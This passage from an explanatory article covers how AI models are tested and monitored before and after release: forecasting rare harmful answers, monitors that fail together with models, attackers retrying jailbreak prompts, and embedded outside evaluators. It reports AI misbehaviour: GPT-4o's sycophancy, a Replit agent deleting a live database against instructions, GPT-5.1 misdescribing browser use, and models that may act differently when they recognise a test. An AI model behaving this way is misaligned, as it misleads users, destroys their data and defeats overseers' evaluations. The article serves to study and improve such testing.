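The saving depends on the assumption that other requests are safe. Testers would need another 30 million randomly sampled trials to show that the remaining 99.9 per cent of requests fail less than once in ten million times. They also need to know what share of requests are about doses. If users ask about doses twice as often as expected, the limit on the overall failure rate doubles.

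A related method, importance sampling, oversamples the model's answers instead of the users' requests. Jones and colleagues suggest using knowledge of what harmful answers look like to estimate the probability of such answers with fewer samples, but they leave this for later research.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues' method uses the probability that each request gets a harmful answer, which an ordinary pass-or-fail test doesn't record. They call this the request's elicitation probability. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request nearly every time but comply once in 10,000 attempts. Even when every request in a small test gets a safe answer, some are more likely to fail than others.

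The method measures this probability for each test request and extrapolates from the highest values. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample tend towards one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which gives a simple pattern for high scores:

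ln(share of requests with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger numbers of requests. On this line, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the riskiest request in 100 and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the riskiest in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the forecast assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests.

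| Requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The forecast is sensitive to the few measurements behind it. If the second measurement were one in 30,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 requests would fall to about one in 310.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For four of Anthropic's models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

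Some forecasts were much further off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Because most of the probabilities were very small, the absolute error still averaged less than two percentage points. A simpler method that assumed the scores followed a bell curve had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, in 72 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

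For most of these results, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether each answer contained a key piece of dangerous information. The forecasts in that experiment were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In another experiment, the researchers used the method to forecast how often different instructions from a developer would lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power. The questions were multiple choice, so the answers may not reflect what the model would do in real use.

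Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most 500,000 requests in their experiments. They expect the method to extend to billions, which they describe as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But forecasting from 1,000 requests to 12 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 12 million, and their tests covered factors of up to about 5,000. The method also depends on later requests coming from the same source as the test requests. If a model fails only when a request contains a certain rare phrase, testing it on 1,000 requests without that phrase will not reveal the risk.

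### When failures are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a separate random draw, so 30 million prompts made from 3,000 templates may count as little more than 3,000 trials.

Failures in use can also be linked, because every user has the same model. Different pharmacists make different mistakes, but a model that has learned the wrong dose for a medicine may give it to everyone who asks. If one request in ten million concerns that medicine, about 1,200 people a week get the wrong dose. If a news story then raises the share to one in 100,000, the number rises to about 120,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

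Multiplying two systems' failure rates can overstate how much the second helps by catching the first one's mistakes, because the two may not fail independently. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 requests, and a monitoring program misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer gets through once in ten million requests. But if the monitor misses a tenth of this model's harmful answers, one gets through in every 100,000 requests.

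Programs written separately tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, each run on a million inputs. Each version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

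Measuring the overlap directly again requires a very large number of tests. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's real mistakes, testers need to see it catch 3,000 of them in a row. If the model makes one mistake per 10,000 requests, collecting that many takes 30 million requests.

Attackers break the assumption because they choose their prompts and can repeat them. If a prompt works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who sends it 30,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker can also revise a prompt after each refusal, which Jones and colleagues' forecasts do not cover. Once a prompt works reliably, the attacker can publish it. A prompt too rare to appear in 30 million random trials could then reach thousands of people within a day, and the developer would have to detect it through monitoring after release.

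## Testing capable systems before and after release

A pre-release score measures a model's performance under test conditions, which users rarely reproduce. They ask different questions, connect the model to other tools, allow it more or less computation, and need it to succeed every time instead of once. Any of these differences can change the result by far more than the margin of error. Data from actual use helps correct for them, but some of it becomes available only after a model has caused harm.

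### Inputs

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a test and those a model receives in use. It can lower the success rate even if the model stays the same. The company assistant in the earlier example succeeds on 98 per cent of password requests and 60 per cent of others, so its overall success rate is 94 per cent when 90 per cent of requests are about passwords. If the company introduces fingerprint login and password requests fall to half of the total, the overall rate falls to 79 per cent.

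The way people use chatbots also changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) noted that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier. A test set built from older requests would probably have contained few such conversations.

Exam-style benchmarks usually end after one answer, whereas in a conversation each answer becomes part of the input for the next. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake in each reply, and the replies are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has about a 5 per cent chance of containing at least one. In practice the replies are not independent, because a model that accepts a false claim early on may build on it for the rest of the conversation.

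An agent's long series of actions can do harm even when each action looks acceptable. In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI argues that safety checks should assess the outcome a sequence of actions is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed. It also wants tests to match real use in length and mix of tasks.

A test in English gives no direct evidence about other languages. Measuring 50 languages separately with 400 items each takes 20,000 items and people who can check them in every language. Measuring only the average over all users takes less work, but if a model's accuracy drops from 80 to 40 per cent in a language that 0.5 per cent of users speak, the average falls by only 0.2 points. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, that language would have 6 million speakers.

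### Tools and surroundings

An agent's success also depends on databases, websites and other programs, which change after the test. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made such changes deliberately. They tested 15 models on GAIA's general-assistant tasks and τ-bench's customer-service tasks. In one set of runs they made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent. In another they renamed fields and changed data formats, and in a third they reworded the instructions. For each change they calculated

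robustness = accuracy with the change / normal accuracy

with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80 to 60 per cent has a robustness of 0.75.

Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions used different words for the same request, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". This order of difficulty is surprising, but it may partly reflect the choice of changes, since Rabanser and colleagues point out that they tested only some of the changes an agent would meet in practice.

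Mistakes also do more harm in real use than in testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which an AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In a closed test environment, the same action would count as one failed task out of several hundred.

### Computation

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task, partly to control costs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in 2026 that these limits can make agents look much less capable than they are. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes runs with increasingly large token budgets on tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and other fields.

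AISI measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has an 80 per cent chance of completing. For the leading models on its narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when allowed at least 10 million tokens. In a larger exercise, models had to break into a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

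Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the evaluator may record a failure when the agent has only run out of tokens.

Token limits also distort estimates of progress, because newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. AISI had estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

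More computation does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

At $10 per million tokens, one attempt at a task costs $25 with 2.5 million tokens and $500 with 50 million. A benchmark of 500 tasks would then cost $12,500 or $250,000. If an evaluator can afford only the smaller budget and the model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the result is a lower limit on the model's ability. This matters most for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker may spend more than the evaluator did. A company that gives its agents less computation than the test allowed should expect worse results than the published score.

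### Repetition

A customer-service agent has to handle the same kind of request correctly thousands of times. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has succeeded c times in n runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

(number of ways to choose k of the c successes) / (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

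With nine successes in ten runs and k = 8, this is 9/45, or 0.2, compared with 1 for ten successes.

The fall from 60 to 25 per cent over eight runs, mentioned earlier, came from OpenAI's GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024. If the agent had a 60 per cent chance of success on every task, the second figure would have been below 2 per cent. It must therefore have handled some tasks almost perfectly and others very unreliably.

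Rabanser and colleagues have since separated reliability into twelve measures covering consistency between runs, robustness to changes, how well an agent predicts its own failures, and the severity of its mistakes. They ran each task five times under unchanged conditions. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents that both average 80 per cent can differ in consistency. If an agent always succeeds on 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the others, its consistency is 1 and its pass^8, the chance that it succeeds in all eight attempts at a task, is 80 per cent. If it has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task, its consistency is 0.36 and its pass^8 is 17 per cent.

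The 15 models appeared between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. The newer models were better at estimating the probability that they had succeeded. They also broke fewer of τ-bench's rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

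Repeated success may have improved more than these results suggest, because the consistency measure deliberately ignores accuracy. A model that always fails a task and a later one that always succeeds both score 1. Pass^k would rise from 0 to 1, which makes it more useful to someone who needs the task done every time. The study's sample is also small. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task only five times, so an agent with an even chance of success on each run would get an average consistency of 0.2 instead of 0.

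### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

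Offline tests of the update, which used fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those that measured behaviour. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before release, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results, and it released the update.

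OpenAI's checks before release included neither a test for sycophancy nor any of its research on related problems, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. A test for sycophancy would not have needed to be large. If the update had raised the share of replies endorsing a user's bad plan from 5 to 25 per cent, for example, a test with 100 prompts would have measured that 20-point difference with a margin of error of less than 10 points.

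A larger trial of the GPT-4o update would not have helped much, because OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of user ratings it had used in training. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and OpenAI believes this favoured agreeable answers. More users in the trial would have given a more precise measure of how much people liked the answers, without showing whether the answers were good for them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

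The ratings were one of several changes in the update, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the user trials looked good. It promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce smaller updates and explain their known limitations. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be subtle.

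### Replaying past conversations

A production evaluation tests a new model on conversations from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a version in which the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. A grading program then checks the new answers for unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. Because the conversations are a sample of actual use, the share of bad answers is also a forecast of how common they will be after release.

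OpenAI tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. For several earlier models, it made the forecasts after their release, using older data. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially between models, replay gave better forecasts than OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts.

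Replay can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. When OpenAI applied its automatic search to the period before GPT-5.1's release, it found that the model was using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The company believes the method would have caught the problem in time. This was the only new form of misbehaviour OpenAI identified in the ChatGPT data, and a single case is weak evidence of how many others the method would catch.

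Adding conversations requires only more computation, but the method still misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At the 12 billion requests a week assumed earlier, a failure at that rate would happen 60,000 times a week. A failure that occurs once in ten million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among a million replayed conversations.

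Real conversations come without an answer key, so a grading program may not be able to check whether advice about someone's tax return is right, though it can detect a banned kind of content fairly easily. Some of OpenAI's checks also rely on reading the model's written reasoning, and would fail if later models reasoned less openly.

The replayed conversations also come from users of the previous model, and a more capable model may attract different requests. OpenAI found that using the most recent data reduces this error. More of the error came from imperfect copies of the conditions in which the model runs, especially its tools. An agent's work may depend on hundreds of responses from programs and websites that have since changed, and letting a test agent act on live systems could be dangerous. To preview the internal use of GPT-5.5, OpenAI took 120,000 records of its employees' work with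 coding agents and had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a program trained to spot the imitations failed only 11.6 per cent of the time. After the imitating model received the original records, the code and other information, the program's failure rate rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing.

Privacy limits which conversations the method can draw on and who can use it. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models. If those people ask different questions from other users, the forecasts will not fully apply to the others. Outside researchers generally cannot see the conversations.

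As a substitute, OpenAI tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users had agreed to share. OpenAI expected little from it, because people may not share their most sensitive conversations and chatbot use has changed since the data was collected. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. With that accuracy, an outsider can tell whether a problem affects roughly one answer in 1,000 or one in 100,000, but often not which of two similar models is better.

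### Releasing to some users first

In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a small share of users and extends it to the rest if no serious problem appears. Unlike replay, this tests the model with users who react to its answers and find new uses for it. It also limits the damage from failures, because fewer users are exposed to them. If 1 per cent of users have the model for a week and make 120 million requests, a failure that occurs once in ten million requests happens about 12 times, compared with 1,200 if all users had the model.

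Those 12 failures are useful only if someone notices them. By the rule of three, 120 million requests without a failure would put the failure rate below one in 40 million, but only if somebody had checked every answer. Developers mostly look at ratings, preferences and patterns of use, which is how the sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed its trial. A short trial also cannot detect harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Extending the trial to several months would help, but by then the developer may want to replace the model. Volunteers can give more detailed feedback, but people who sign up to try new software are unlikely to be typical users.

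### Monitoring and incident reports

After a full release, developers can keep checking a random sample of conversations. The sample covers the current mix of requests, including uses that did not exist during testing, and developers can use it to check whether their pre-release forecasts were right. It has to be very large to catch rare failures. A monitoring program that checks one in every 1,000 of 12 billion weekly requests will check 12 million a week. A failure that happens once in ten million requests will appear in that sample about once a week on average, and in 30 per cent of weeks it won't appear. When it does appear, reviewers still have to find it among the program's false alarms.

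Incident reports from users and staff do not depend on sampling, so they can reveal very rare failures. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. People are also more likely to report a deleted file than a flattering answer, so sycophancy would be easy to miss.

Developers can turn incidents into new test items. OpenAI did this after long-running agents misbehaved while its employees were using them. It paused internal use of the model, built tests from the failures, and found that improving the model's results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in use. With this approach, harm occurs before the test exists, but trying a model on employees first can keep some of that harm inside the company. The new tests also cover only failures similar to those that have already happened.

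### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score overstates how well it will behave after release, and adding more items of the same kind will not correct this. Testing with conversations from real use reduces the problem. When OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether records came from a test, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests. For some conventional benchmarks, it labelled almost all the records as tests. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of behaviour after release when the model recognizes the test, although recognition does not prove that the model behaves differently.

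### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because the developer's staff may already have been using the model for months. Apollo gives the example of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, which arose well before the final version. The risk also depends on things that a test of the model cannot show, such as whether the developer monitors all uses of the model.

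In September 2026, after details of that attack became public, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators with deep access can study this material and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees received office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports.

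METR used this access to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the hidden evidence, much of which METR says could be read in more than one way.

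An earlier review shows that a company's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic block publication, but the company removed nothing. However, they had seen only an internal report. Evaluators with deeper access learn more that a company wants to keep secret, so more access can lead to more removals.

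OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. Their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but also concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

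Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. It may publicly explain what limited its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine the tests, including how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception and manipulation. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for further access.

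Publication can also be slow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but people may keep using the model without knowing about the flaw.

Under the stricter terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they may not publish any results about such models. OpenAI can also ask them to remove other non-public information from the report. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee would learn of a fault found only in an internal model, but the public would not.
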